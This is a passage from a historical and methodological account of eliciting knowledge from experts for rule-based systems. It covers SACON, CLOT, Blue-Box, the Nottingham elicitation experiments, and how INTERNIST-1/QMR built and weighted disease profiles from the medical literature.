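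This gave the expert a definite question to answer at every step, much as difficult patients had done for MYCIN's physicians. It also taught the expert how the program worked, which made it easier to think of more rules. But the questions came only from goals and rules already stated, so a session could end without anyone mentioning an exception that a real patient might have brought to mind.

By the final phase, the knowledge base is largely complete. The builders test it and add single rules for unusual cases without changing its overall structure. Davis had designed TEIRESIAS for this stage. Bennett and Engelmore thought that an expert could conduct only a small fraction of the necessary exchanges directly with a program, and they wanted the inference structure settled early. Without that structure, they wrote, the expert typically produces "a confused and unusable web of facts". They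 suspected that a poor inference structure caused as many failures as a poorly chosen knowledge format.

### What SACON's 170 rules took

Bennett and Engelmore estimated that the expert spent two person-months explaining the task and formulating the knowledge, and that implementing and testing the rules took about the same amount of time. This came to an average of about four hours for each of the first 170 rules, and each further rule took about two hours.

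The gap between the average and the marginal figure gives a rough idea of how much work did not depend on the number of rules. The total is 170 × 4 = 680 hours, which matches four person-months of 170 hours each. No maintenance is included, so the cost formula introduced earlier reduces to:

H = M + n·r

680 = M + 170 × 2

M = 340

On these numbers, half the work went into the task model and half into the rules, but this is only an illustration. Bennett and Engelmore warn that their averages hide wide variation in how effort was divided between writing rules and other tasks. The calculation also assumes that early rules took no longer than late ones. If the average rule took three hours, the task model's share would fall from 340 hours to 170. But the estimate leaves out meetings and the initial formulation of the problem, and at least some of that time belongs in M.

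Two person-months also come to about 340 hours, but the match is a coincidence, because the expert spent time on both the task model and the rules. The 340 hours amount to two hours of the expert's time per rule, more than twice what PUFF's physiologist spent.

The other two person-months may understate the engineers' work. An engineer has to be present to play the part of EMYCIN, and Bennett and Engelmore do not say whether they counted that time. If an engineer sat through all of the expert's 340 hours and the estimate omits the engineer's time, the total rises to 1,020 hours, or six per rule.

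### CLOT and its medical student

Bennett and Engelmore's second system, CLOT, diagnosed bleeding disorders. Blood clots in two stages. Small cells called platelets first form a temporary plug at the injury, and a chain of enzymes then produces fibrin, a protein that makes the plug firm. CLOT used the patient's history to judge which stage was faulty, then judged again using six laboratory tests. If the two answers agreed, it went on to a more specific diagnosis. It could choose among 13 diagnoses.

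The builders produced about 60 rules in about 60 person-hours, or one hour per rule. They spent the first of three days on the main medical concepts and the strategy for diagnosis, and the other two on detailed rules and data entry. If the days were equally long, the first day's work took about 20 person-hours, and each rule took about 40 minutes after that.

Lenat (1980), in a progress report on Stanford's tools for building expert systems, describes the same project as ten hours of discussion followed by ten hours of entering and debugging. Those 20 hours would equal 60 person-hours if three people took part throughout, but neither account gives the number of participants. Lenat also gives "a few weeks" for the whole implementation, presumably because the sessions were spread out. The reported time for this small system is therefore 20 hours, 60 hours, three days or a few weeks, depending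 on what the writer counted. Per-rule figures from different projects, which go as low as the 77 seconds reported for later pathology systems, also need to be read with caution.

CLOT took fewer hours per rule than SACON partly because the tools had improved. EMYCIN now accepted rules in shorthand, so the person supplying the knowledge could type five conditions on two lines. The program then expanded the abbreviations and prompted the user to confirm them. It also set up much of the data structure automatically. Another reason is that Bennett already had experience from working on SACON.

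The source of the knowledge probably mattered at least as much. David Goldman, a third-year medical student at the University of Missouri, supplied it, and no specialist had refined it. A student who has just studied clotting can still recite the two stages and the tests for each, but according to Musen, experienced haematologists can no longer easily put much of their skill into words. CLOT's hour per rule is therefore a poor guide to how long the same rules would have taken with a specialist.

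One of the printed rules shows some of what CLOT lacked. If a patient has bled significantly and the fault lies in a particular part of the enzyme chain, CLOT concludes that the patient has "one or more" of a group of conditions that includes haemophilia A, von Willebrand's syndrome and several rarer deficiencies, without choosing between them. In the sample consultation, a 90-year-old woman has bleeding into a joint, and haemophilia A comes first on the list, although inherited haemophilia A mainly affects men. CLOT had collected her age and sex, but the rule uses neither. A haematologist would probably have wanted further rules at this point.

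CLOT was built mainly to study the beginning phase. Its builders did not present it as a finished consultant, and Lenat made no claims for its clinical expertise. The team recorded the sessions and outlined the topics that came up, hoping that general ideas about diagnosis could prompt specialists in other fields. The team was already writing a program to use the outline this way.

Bennett and Engelmore conjectured that the "arduous task" of adding truly expert knowledge could go faster with CLOT's structure in place, but they had no opportunity to test this. If they were right, a project could use a student for the beginning phase and save the specialist for the rest. However, the student's structure might simply be the textbook one. A haematologist who reasons in a different order would then have to rebuild it or force their knowledge into an unsuitable framework.

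### Students first, residents afterwards

For comparison, Bennett and Engelmore's chapter refers readers to an experiment that two medical students, Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber, carried out on a psychiatric ward in Palo Alto in 1983. Their paper, *Knowledge Engineering: A Daily Activity on a Hospital Ward* (1984), describes how they used EMYCIN to build Blue-Box, a program that advised on treating depression. They had no training in knowledge engineering and worked on the program alongside their normal duties during a two-month clinical placement. They deliberately did without a senior specialist, and three psychiatry residents supplied the clinical judgement.

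The students first drafted a structure from textbooks, journals and the ward's discharge summaries. They checked it by asking the residents to imagine a telephone call from a general practitioner about a depressed patient. Then they gave the residents a list of the available findings and asked them to "reason backward" by describing the ideal candidate for each class of drug and for each drug within it. The residents said this was far easier than structuring the subject themselves. The students tried not to steer the answers, even when they knew what the literature recommended, and added new findings to the list when the residents' reasoning required them.

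The residents spent about 22 hours: four on the structure, ten on the knowledge that became 200 rules, and eight on checking and testing. They therefore spent less than seven minutes per rule. The students spent about 280 hours, at four hours a day each, seven days a week, for five weeks. Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber reported a total of 300 hours, or 1.5 hours per rule, and considered this consistent with CLOT. They did not count the ten hours spent training a resident to take over the program.

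| System | Rules counted | Who supplied the judgement | That person's hours | Reported hours per rule, all people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | 55 | One lung physiologist | Under 50 | Not given |
| SACON | 170 | One expert on MARC | About 340 | 4 |
| CLOT | 60 | One third-year medical student | Not given | 1 |
| Blue-Box | 200 | Three psychiatric residents | About 22 | 1.5 |

Blue-Box supports part of the conjecture. The students' structure generally needed no change when more experienced doctors became involved, and the doctors then supplied knowledge quickly. However, the work still had to be done, and it moved to the two students, who were not being paid as engineers and thought the exercise worthwhile because it taught them psychiatry. Medical students did similar work on INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine, by writing disease profiles.

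The support is limited because Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber had no comparison group of residents building the same system from nothing, so the hours saved are unknown. The residents may have readily accepted the structure because it was good, or because they found it easier to fill in a reasonable framework than to question it, as a physician might with a suggestion from TEIRESIAS.

The quality of the advice is even less certain. Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber did not formally compare Blue-Box with experienced clinicians. They ran cases from the discharge summaries of former patients and found "a general consistency" between the program's advice and the treatment planned at discharge. But they had used summaries from the same ward to draft the structure, and senior psychiatrists at that hospital had trained all three residents. The agreement therefore mainly shows that Blue-Box reproduced the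 ward's habits, which the students themselves described as "very 'drug oriented'". They did not claim that it would work elsewhere. The experiment cannot show whether a senior specialist would have refined the rules in a few more hours or rejected the structure altogether.

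## Experiments comparing ways of questioning experts

The builders of MYCIN and Blue-Box formed impressions of which questions their specialists could answer most easily, but they were busy building their systems and had little reason to try a second way of questioning on the same material. In the late 1980s, a group at the University of Nottingham began running experiments to compare questioning techniques.

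### Six techniques and one patient

In *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt divides the techniques into natural ones, in which specialists explain or show their work much as they might anyway, and contrived ones, which set them an unfamiliar task. Shadbolt's examples are mostly about rocks. The example here is invented and continues the earlier one about iron deficiency. In that example, a haematologist gave a ferritin cut-off of 30 micrograms per litre but forgot that inflammation raises ferritin. The new patient is a 58-year-old woman with active rheumatoid arthritis, a low haemoglobin, small red cells and a ferritin of 70. The haematologist would suspect that she is short of iron, and the engineer needs to find out what leads the haematologist to suspect this.

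In a structured interview, the engineer first asks for a ten-minute outline of the task, covering the possible diagnoses, the findings that affect the choice, and the main rules that connect them. The engineer then goes through the rules one at a time with a short list of prepared questions. Asking "Why would you do that?" turns a bare statement into a rule, and asking what would happen if a condition were not true produces rules for other patients. The engineer also asks whether each rule always holds. The haematologist may then remember that the cut-off of 30 fails in patients with inflammation, but may also just say yes. Interviews also yield only what a specialist can put into words.

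In protocol analysis, the engineer records a specialist working on a problem, usually while thinking aloud, then transcribes the recording, or protocol, and breaks it into separate facts and steps. Given the woman's results, the haematologist might remark that the cells are small and that a ferritin of 70 would normally be reassuring but is not with active arthritis. The exception comes up because this patient has arthritis. In a variant called shadowing, a second specialist provides the commentary. Protocol analysis can show when and in what order a specialist uses a piece of knowledge, but there is rarely time for more than a few cases. Thinking aloud is also tiring, and it can disrupt a skill that normally runs without conscious thought, as happens to drivers who try to attend to everything they do.

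For card sorting, the engineer writes the name of one condition on each card. The haematologist sorts the cards into piles, names the piles, and then sorts all the cards again on a different basis. Three sorts of five cards might give these results:

| Card | Size of red cells | Ferritin | Inherited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron deficiency | Small | Low | No |
| Thalassaemia trait | Small | Not low | Yes |
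| Anaemia of inflammation | Normal | Not low | No |
| Anaemia of kidney disease | Normal | Not low | No |
| Vitamin B12 deficiency | Large | Not low | No |

The engineer can read a rule from each row, such as "if the cells are small, the ferritin is low and the condition is not inherited, then it is iron deficiency". The last condition is unnecessary because iron deficiency is the only card with low ferritin. Inflammation and kidney disease have identical rows, so the haematologist would have to sort again, perhaps by kidney function. Shadbolt's expert sorted 18 kinds of igneous rock seven times, which gave a rule for andesite with seven conditions, several of which may be redundant.

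Card sorting is fast and easy to analyse, but the haematologist has to put iron deficiency in one ferritin pile, so the piles don't record the exception. Shadbolt warns that experts may leave out important caveats when they sort cards, and advises engineers to record the session because people add comments and qualifications as they sort.

Laddering produces a diagram of how the concepts in a subject are related, often a hierarchy. The engineer starts from one item and uses fixed prompts to move to others. Asking what iron-deficiency anaemia is an example of leads up to the anaemias with small red cells. Asking for other examples of those leads across to thalassaemia trait, and asking for kinds of iron deficiency leads down to those caused by bleeding or poor diet. The engineer also asks for the key difference between neighbouring items. For iron deficiency and the anaemia of inflammation,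 the haematologist would probably name ferritin, which is low in the first and normal or high in the second. That is correct, but the woman with arthritis may have both conditions, and a diagram that shows them as alternatives has no obvious place for her.

In "twenty questions", also called the limited-information task, the engineer has a case in mind and tells the haematologist only that a 58-year-old woman is tired. The haematologist has to ask for every other fact. If the haematologist hears that the ferritin is 70 and then asks about inflammatory disease, the engineer learns that inflammation matters and when it matters. The engineer needs a prepared sheet of answers and enough knowledge of haematology to understand the questions.

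The critical decision method starts from a real incident in which a specialist had to make a difficult decision. A haematologist, for example, might recall a patient whose family doctor had ruled out iron deficiency because the ferritin was 70, and who turned out to have a bleeding tumour of the bowel. The interviewer and the haematologist go through the incident three times, first to establish the order of events, then to discuss what the haematologist noticed and considered at each decision, and finally to ask what might have changed the decision or how a novice could have gone wrong. A session typically takes about two hours. The method is probably well suited to recovering forgotten exceptions, since people tend to remember cases in which the usual rule failed. However, specialists with heavy workloads sometimes merge several incidents into one.

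### Clauses per minute

*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared the structured interview, protocol analysis, card sorting and laddering. The experts questioned were 16 archaeologists, eight who specialised in flint tools and eight in pottery. Neither subject is medical, but identifying a flint from its features is somewhat like diagnosis.

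Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) explain in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* that each expert had one natural session, either an interview or thinking aloud, followed by one contrived session, either card sorting or laddering. If the groups were equal, only two flint experts and two pottery experts went through each of the four pairings.

The researchers rewrote everything the experts had said as rules in simple English and counted the conditions, or clauses. They then calculated:

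gain per minute = clauses ÷ (minutes in the session + minutes spent transcribing and coding)

By this measure, protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four techniques. Card sorting and laddering did well, and they tended to produce knowledge that complemented the knowledge from the natural sessions. Some of the patterns differed between flints and pottery.

The measure favours techniques whose output already looks like rules, because those take less time to code. It also adds the expert's minutes to the engineer's, although only the engineer does the coding. Some invented figures show why this matters to a hospital with one haematologist:

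| | Thinking aloud | Laddering |
|---|---|---|
| Session, specialist and engineer together | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Transcribing and coding, engineer alone | 240 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Clauses obtained | 90 | 60 |
| Clauses per minute, as at Nottingham | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Clauses per minute of the specialist's time | 3 | 2 |

In this example, laddering is twice as efficient by the Nottingham measure, but thinking aloud makes better use of the haematologist. The same could have been true of the archaeologists, because Shadbolt and colleagues mention that protocol analysis eventually captured a large amount of knowledge, some of it hard to get in any other way.

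Counting clauses also gives a redundant condition from a card sort as much weight as the exception for inflammation. In 1987 the psychologist Robert Hoffman had proposed a stricter measure, the number of informative propositions a method produced per minute of total task time, along with practical criteria such as simplicity, brevity and flexibility. A proposition was informative if it added something to what the engineer had already collected. Hoffman's experts also worked outside medicine, interpreting aerial photographs and planning airlifts.

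Burton and colleagues also tested elicitation on people who knew nothing about the subject, and these novices built plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. A large number of sensible-looking rules is therefore poor evidence that an engineer has captured expertise. The guesses of Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders support the same conclusion.

### From factory lighting to abdominal pain

Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987), in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, went further and put their rules into a working expert system. They questioned one expert on another non-medical subject, how to light industrial products for inspection. Two engineers separately extracted rules from a structured interview and from a session of twenty questions. These techniques yielded about the same number of rules, and a card sort yielded fewer. The engineers agreed slightly more often about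 the interview. A smaller share of the rules from twenty questions could be used in the expert system.

When the team mailed the agreed rules to the expert for checking, she accepted about the same proportion from each technique. This provided some check on quality, though she was judging knowledge she had supplied herself. Shadbolt also concludes from the study that an expert's opinion of a technique is no guide to its value. Experts often feel they are performing badly when they sort cards, even when the yield is good. An engineer who dropped every exercise that a specialist disliked might therefore lose useful knowledge.

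The Nottingham experiments on individual techniques also covered rocks, glacial features, metal corrosion, driving hazards, sport, transport and fruit. Their only medical subject was the diagnosis of acute abdominal conditions. In *Laddering*, Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues (1994) compared laddering with three other techniques on this subject, with 32 final-year medical students as participants, and laddering was the most productive.

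Using students allowed a larger experiment, but it may have made laddering look better than it is, because laddering relies on the textbook organisation that students, like the one behind CLOT, have recently learned. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of these techniques using practising clinicians since then.

Research on software development gives a different ranking. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) systematically reviewed experiments on ways for developers to find out what a program should do. Interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques, and card sorting and thinking aloud were less effective. The evidence against thinking aloud as a first choice is therefore fairly consistent, but the value of card sorting seems to depend on the subject and on what the researchers count.

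### Whether a model helps

Musen had advised builders to agree on the structure of a problem before collecting detailed rules, as had Bennett and Engelmore. Corbridge, Major and Shadbolt tested a version of this advice in 1995, in an experiment that Shadbolt and colleagues describe. The participants were knowledge engineers, who had three hours to turn two transcripts about respiratory disease, including a doctor's comments, into a knowledge base. Of the 55 engineers who agreed to take part, 29 returned usable work.

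Nine engineers received a detailed model of systematic diagnosis, which researchers had developed from recordings of doctors at work. Another nine received a general scheme for dividing knowledge into layers, and 11 received no model. Those without a model did best, identifying on average 75% of the 20 diseases and 41% of the available pieces of knowledge. The engineers with the diagnostic model found 55% and 34%, and those with the general scheme found 50% and 28%.

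The result was awkward for the researchers, who were prominent advocates of modelling. They suggested that an unfamiliar model might slow people down at first and help them later, and noted that the group with the general scheme included fewer people currently active in knowledge acquisition. They also accepted that models might hinder the work in some circumstances. The experiment did not test one of the main uses of a model, which is to help engineers decide what to ask. SACON's engineer could use the agreed structure to choose the next question, but the engineers in this experiment had finished transcripts and nobody to question. The result is evidence against expecting quick gains from a ready-made model, but it provides little evidence about a model that an engineer and a specialist build together.

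### Why there are so few experiments

Psychologists usually want enough participants for chance differences between people to even out. Shadbolt and colleagues give more than 20 experts as an example of a large enough sample, but note that such a group is difficult to assemble and expensive to test. Researchers have instead studied one expert closely, used students, or chosen topics in which everyone is an expert, as in a Nottingham experiment where 75 people identified fruit. Each approach makes the results harder to apply to scarce specialists such as haematologists.

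Experiments with small samples have produced conflicting results. Burton and colleagues found that showing archaeologists the rules from their earlier sessions affected how much they produced afterwards. A later experiment with 24 corrosion experts found no such effect.

Experts also differ from one another in ways that affect the results. Shadbolt contrasts academics, who value theory and are used to explaining it, with practitioners, who think in terms of the cases they handle. In a hospital, a professor of haematology might do well at laddering and a ward doctor at discussing last week's patients. Personality may matter too. Among the medical students in the abdominal experiment, introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but produced more rules. With only two experts per pairing, one talkative expert could noticeably change the averages.

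The hardest problem is judging the elicited knowledge itself. Researchers can check students' knowledge against their teachers', but they usually have no such standard for a leading specialist. In an experiment with 32 geology students, where a standard did exist, the group as a whole covered the subject well, but each student covered only about 30% of it. The students rarely misidentified a rock, so they evidently knew more than their sessions revealed. If specialists are similar, one or two sessions will leave most of the knowledge base unwritten, however efficient the technique.

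Without a set of correct answers to compare the knowledge against, the researchers would have to test it by using it. They could build an expert system from each technique's rules, run all the systems on the same patients and ask independent specialists to judge the advice. Evaluating MYCIN alone had required a lot of work from specialists, so testing four techniques this way would be a large project.

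Researchers had little incentive to run experiments comparing methods. In the 1990s the field organised a series of shared problems called Sisyphus. The third, on identifying igneous rocks, was planned as a proper comparison of methods, with records of time and effort, but it drew the fewest participants of the series. Most groups that took part kept no record of how they had worked, and many supplemented the supplied interviews with outside sources. Shadbolt and colleagues blame a lack of funding and the fear of a detailed and unfavourable comparison with rival methods.

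### Questioning infectious-disease specialists

Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, questioned practising specialists using only the critical decision method, with no comparison group. Islam interviewed ten infectious-disease specialists at two hospitals in Salt Lake City. All were board-certified and had at least five years of full-time clinical work, and they averaged 18.5 years of experience. Each recalled a recent, complex case that had been hard to diagnose or treat. Islam established the timeline of the case, asked about the decisions in detail, and then posed hypothetical questions, such as what the specialist would have done about a different organism.

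Some of the answers could have become rules. One specialist would usually consider stopping antibiotics for a spinal infection after six months if the patient had no artificial material left in the body. But this patient had nearly died for the second time from a very similar infection and was tolerating the drug well, so the specialist was considering continuing it indefinitely. An engineer could record both the usual rule and the reasons for departing from it.

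Other answers would be difficult to put into a rule. The specialists often preferred to watch and wait. One said this takes nerve because colleagues regard a complication from an antibiotic as bad luck, but ask why the doctor did nothing if an untreated patient gets worse. Some of MYCIN's certainty factors were raised out of caution, but a number like that would not show whether the doctor was worried about the patient or about blame. Islam and colleagues grouped such answers into three sources of difficulty, including social and emotional pressure, and five ways of coping, including watchful waiting and asking colleagues for help.

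The researchers acknowledged that the specialists relied on memory and could not put all their knowledge into words, and that a single interviewer might have influenced the conversations. They also cautioned that the views of infectious-disease specialists might not apply to other doctors. Asking for complex and vivid cases probably left out much of the specialists' routine prescribing, which a rule-based system would also need to cover. The study aimed to guide the design of decision-support software, so the team produced themes instead of rules, and its results cannot be compared with the Nottingham figures for knowledge gained per minute.

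## How INTERNIST-1 and QMR moved from one diagnostician to the medical literature

Jack Myers was better qualified than most specialists whom knowledge engineers question, and he had more time. He had a photographic memory, and good doctors brought him patients they could not diagnose. He chaired the department of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh from 1955 to 1970, then took a post with no department to run and chose computer-assisted diagnosis as his research. Myers writes in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that he chose it partly because internal medicine, the branch that treats adult illness mainly without surgery, had grown too large for any one person to know. His other reason was that busy doctors often failed to think of the right diagnosis, particularly an unusual one, even when they knew the relevant facts.

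The resulting program, INTERNIST-1, and its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), store disease profiles instead of if-then rules. A profile lists the findings that doctors have reported in patients with one disease and gives each finding two numbers. Each entry still works like two small rules. The entry for jaundice in alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, amounts to "if the patient has jaundice, then give alcoholic hepatitis a little weight" and "if the patient has alcoholic hepatitis, then expect jaundice about half the time". Someone has to find, word, weigh and test each entry, just as with a rule.

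Profiles also remove much of the engineer's work, which makes it easier to see how much of the work is medical. Van Ginneken (1999) points out in *Diagnostic Support* that MYCIN's rules mixed medical facts with instructions about what to do next, whereas a profile contains only facts about a disease. Physicians could therefore maintain the profiles with little help from a knowledge engineer, but the work still took decades.

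### Explaining cases to a computer scientist

Myers's partner was Harry Pople, a computer scientist who knew no medicine. Pople had trained under the psychologists who developed protocol analysis, and he had Myers think aloud as they worked through dozens of published cases with full clinical data and known diagnoses. At each small step, Myers had to explain what a piece of information meant and why it made him consider a particular disease. He felt afterwards that he had undergone "a sort of 'psychoanalysis'", and colleagues nicknamed the project "Jack in the box".

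Pople's first program linked each abnormal state in the body to the states it could cause, then searched this network for a chain that explained all of a patient's findings. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that the running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. If the patient had two unrelated diseases, or even one finding that no disease explained, the search never reached an answer. The team gave up this approach after about a year.

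Myers blamed his own explanations. He had talked about anatomy and physiology so that Pople could follow each step of his reasoning, and Pople had conscientiously put it all into the program. But Myers wrote that a diagnostician uses such knowledge in only a minority of cases, and that the rest of the time it is "subconscious". In Musen's later terms, Myers had partly reconstructed his method for his listener. Everything he told Pople may have been correct, but it was still a poor model of how he reached a diagnosis. The two accounts of the failure are compatible, since every extra detail gave the program more to search.

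Myers then proposed a more empirical approach that went straight from findings to diseases, with few causes in between. He dated its basic structure to 1972, but Randolph Miller, who joined as a second-year medical student in March 1973, remembered that the team was only then abandoning the old program. Miller could already write software, and he spent much of his time explaining Myers and Pople to each other.

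### Two independent reports

Myers decided to build the new knowledge base from the peer-reviewed literature, although he could have dictated much of it from memory and most builders of expert systems at the time relied on interviews. A finding could enter a profile only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had observed themselves, so a paper that quoted an earlier one did not count as the second report.

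Feigenbaum had argued that a specialist's most valuable knowledge is private and missing from textbooks. Myers's decision mostly narrowed the task rather than contradicting this claim. Journals contain many careful descriptions of how diseases affect patients. They contain much less about what a doctor should do when test results are incomplete, and MYCIN's rules often had to cover that too.

Relying on the literature also made it harder to fit a profile to a single patient, a risk with TEIRESIAS's corrections. Myers refused to adjust a profile merely to make the program do better on a test case. When the program missed a diagnosis that a biopsy or post-mortem had confirmed, he performed what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system" to look for a gap in the profiles. He filled the gap only if published evidence supported doing so.

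### Making one profile

Volunteers did most of the reading. Myers's reputation attracted senior medical students and residents, who built profiles during elective periods, as well as some faculty members at Pittsburgh and elsewhere. Miller describes the procedure they followed.

A contributor chose a disease without a profile and read textbooks for an overview of it. The contributor then found 50 to 250 journal articles and listed every abnormality that passed the two-group test. This reading usually took two to four weeks full-time. Until 1988, contributors wrote their lists by hand on spreadsheets.

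Contributors had to word each finding in the project's own vocabulary, which was mostly Myers's work and eventually grew to about 5,000 terms. If no existing term fit, they wrote a new one in the standard order of body part, nature of the finding, and any qualifications, as in "abdomen pain right upper quadrant exacerbated by exercise". Where the articles conflicted or left something out, they consulted specialists in the disease. Draft profiles contained 85 findings on average, with a range of 25 to 250, and links to eight to ten related diseases. The profile of a heart attack, for example, included a link to the profile of a blocked artery in the brain, because a heart attack predisposes patients to one.

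Myers then led a seminar on the draft. The group compared it with profiles of similar diseases, tried to reconcile numbers that did not agree, and sent the contributor back to the library when something seemed to be missing. Many of the suggestions about what might be missing came from Myers's memory. Comparing profiles was also a simple, effective way to find gaps. For example, if the profile of tuberculosis that has spread through the body included urinary tract findings and a new profile of a similarly widespread fungal infection had none, someone needed to check whether the fungus did not affect the urinary tract or the contributor had overlooked those findings.

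After the seminar, Myers tested the profile on an invented patient with a textbook case of the disease and then on harder cases from real patients. The team ran about 2,000 test cases in the first two decades and repeated all the textbook cases every two or three years to check that later changes had done no damage.

Two to four weeks is 80 to 160 hours, so the reading alone took roughly one to two hours per finding. That is close to the reported times of an hour per rule for CLOT and an hour and a half for Blue-Box, although an entry in a profile is simpler than a rule with several conditions. The figure excludes the specialists' time, the seminar and the testing. It also doesn't reflect that a student or resident could do nearly all the reading.

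The team also had to record a good deal of common sense that no contributor would have found in a journal. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports about 6,500 relations among the findings, for example that a patient with infrequent periods must be female.

### What the two numbers mean

The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly a doctor who sees the finding should suspect the disease. A 0 means the finding is too common to suggest any particular disease. A 1 means the disease is a rare cause of the finding, a 3 means it is the most common cause but not the overwhelming one, and a 5 means it is the only cause. The frequency, from 1 to 5, estimates how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 1 means rarely, a 3 about half the time, and a 5 essentially always.

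These entries come from the profile of alcoholic hepatitis that Miller and colleagues printed:

| Finding | Evoking strength | Frequency | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0 | 4 | Most patients have it, but so do patients with countless other illnesses |
| Jaundice | 1 | 3 | About half have it, but other diseases usually cause it |
| Recent drinking | 2 | 4 | Most have it, and it points modestly towards the disease |
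| Mallory bodies (protein clumps in liver cells) | 3 | 3 | Only half have them, but this disease is their commonest cause |
| A type of white blood cell around the liver's small vessels | 3 | 5 | Essentially all have it, and this disease is its commonest cause |

The highest evoking strength in the profile is 3, and only findings that require a liver biopsy reach it. A doctor who has only talked to the patient and taken blood has to base the diagnosis on many weak clues.

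The program converted these numbers into points. For each matching finding, a disease gained 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points, corresponding to evoking strengths of 0 to 5. It lost 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 points for each finding it should have produced but the patient lacked, depending on the finding's frequency. A third number, the import, measured how important it was to explain a finding, whatever the diagnosis. A disease lost 2, 6, 10, 20 or 40 points for each finding it left unexplained, depending on the finding's import.

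Suppose a patient has been drinking recently and has jaundice, fever and Mallory bodies. Alcoholic hepatitis scores 10 + 4 + 1 + 20 = 35. The patient's appetite is normal, though most people with the disease lose theirs, so the score falls by 15, leaving 20. The patient also has a massively enlarged spleen, which has the maximum import of 5 and does not appear in the disease's profile, so the score falls by another 40, to −20.

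If the contributor had missed two good reports of massive spleens in alcoholic hepatitis, the omission would hurt this patient's diagnosis. Even a listing with an evoking strength of 1 would have added 4 points, for a total of 24. Myers considered omissions particularly troublesome because the program treated a missing finding as one that never occurs in the disease. The two-group rule kept out doubtful findings, but it also excluded genuine findings that only one group had described, which then counted against the correct diagnosis.

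The scoring also favoured diseases that affect many organs, because their profiles listed more findings that could earn points. The team had to split some of these diseases into separate profiles. Lupus, for example, got one for its effects on the kidneys and another for its effects on the brain, both linked to the parent disease, so that the program could compare lupus in the kidney with other kidney diseases on equal terms.

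### The number that still needed Myers

A contributor could work out a frequency by counting. If 15 of the 31 patients in a published series had jaundice, the frequency was 3. The evoking strength was much harder to work out, because it depends on every other disease that causes the same finding.

Some invented figures show the problem. A hospital sees 40 patients a year with alcoholic hepatitis, and half of them, 20, have jaundice. Other diseases bring in 180 more patients with jaundice. The share of jaundice due to alcoholic hepatitis is

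20 / (20 + 180) = 10%

which suggests an evoking strength of 1. At a second hospital, other diseases bring in only 20 patients with jaundice. The share is now 20 / (20 + 20) = 50%, and the evoking strength should be about 3. The frequency is the same at both hospitals. A study of alcoholic hepatitis supplies the 20 but not the 180, and nobody had published the missing figure for thousands of findings.

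Myers and other senior clinicians supplied most of the evoking strengths from experience. The 500 profiles averaged 85 findings each, so they required more than 40,000 judgements. Once about half the knowledge base existed, the work became easier because contributors could look up a finding's strengths for other diseases and set the new one relative to them. MYCIN's physicians had chosen certainty factors for new rules in much the same way. Working from earlier strengths saves clinicians time, but an early misjudgement can spread to later profiles.

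Miller describes the frequencies, by contrast, as firmly based on the literature. In 1982, however, he, Pople and Myers had called all the numbers "judgmental", because in most cases the literature held no true quantitative information. Miller's later description may fit the QMR years better, when contributors recorded the patient counts behind each frequency. The import was a matter of clinical opinion throughout. The published studies therefore determined which findings belonged in a profile and, at best, one of the three numbers used to weigh them, the frequency.

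### Diseases known from single patients

Contributors could usually find a large series for a common disease, such as a hospital's review of its last 500 cases. For very rare diseases, such as a cancer that starts in the heart muscle, and newly discovered ones, such as Legionnaires' disease in 1976 and 1977, they could find only reports of individual patients. They had to assemble the series themselves, treating each report as one patient and comparing what the doctors had seen.

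If nine of twelve reports mention breathlessness, for example, the contributor might set its frequency at 4. That number could easily be wrong, because doctors tend to publish their more unusual patients, and the other three reports may not mention breathlessness either because the patients breathed normally or because the doctors did not think it worth recording. Evoking strengths would be even harder to judge, since hardly anyone has the experience to say how often such a rare disease causes a common symptom.

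The team treated profiles of new diseases as provisional. Larger case series on Legionnaires' disease appeared in 1979 and 1980, and Myers reviewed the disease again from scratch in 1980. For an exceedingly rare cancer, such a series may never appear. The literature is still probably a better source than an interview, because a heart specialist may see one such patient in a career, or none, while a contributor with a dozen case reports can compare a dozen patients.

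### Why Myers refused a richer model

By 1982 the knowledge base held more than 500 disease profiles. Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult published cases. It diagnosed them about as well as the doctors who had treated the patients, but less well than the experts who had discussed the cases at conferences. Miller's group judged it not reliable enough for clinical use.

The faults they identified lay mainly in the program's reasoning and in what a profile could express. Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, gives an example from the profile of portal hypertension, or raised pressure in the veins leading to the liver. The profile lists swollen veins in the gullet and vomiting of blood as separate findings, although portal hypertension explains the vomited blood only if the patient has the swollen veins. The program could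 therefore attribute the blood to portal hypertension in a patient with normal veins, and stop looking for the actual source, such as an ulcer. Profiles could also record almost nothing about timing. In appendicitis, pain typically starts around the navel and moves to the lower right within hours, but a list of findings cannot record that order.

Pople's remedy was a new system called CADUCEUS, which would combine causes with a classification of diseases. It required data on which findings led to which others, when each appeared and how severe it was. Myers began to collect this information but became frustrated because published series rarely described the course of an illness, and those that did had no common way of doing so. According to Miller, Myers finally observed that he had given the knowledge base a "person-decade" and did not have another "person-century" of work left in his lifetime.

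The person-century was a remark rather than an estimate, but it reflected a real difficulty. A project that takes its knowledge from publications can represent only what they record. To go beyond the publications, Myers would presumably have had to question specialists disease by disease or study patients himself.

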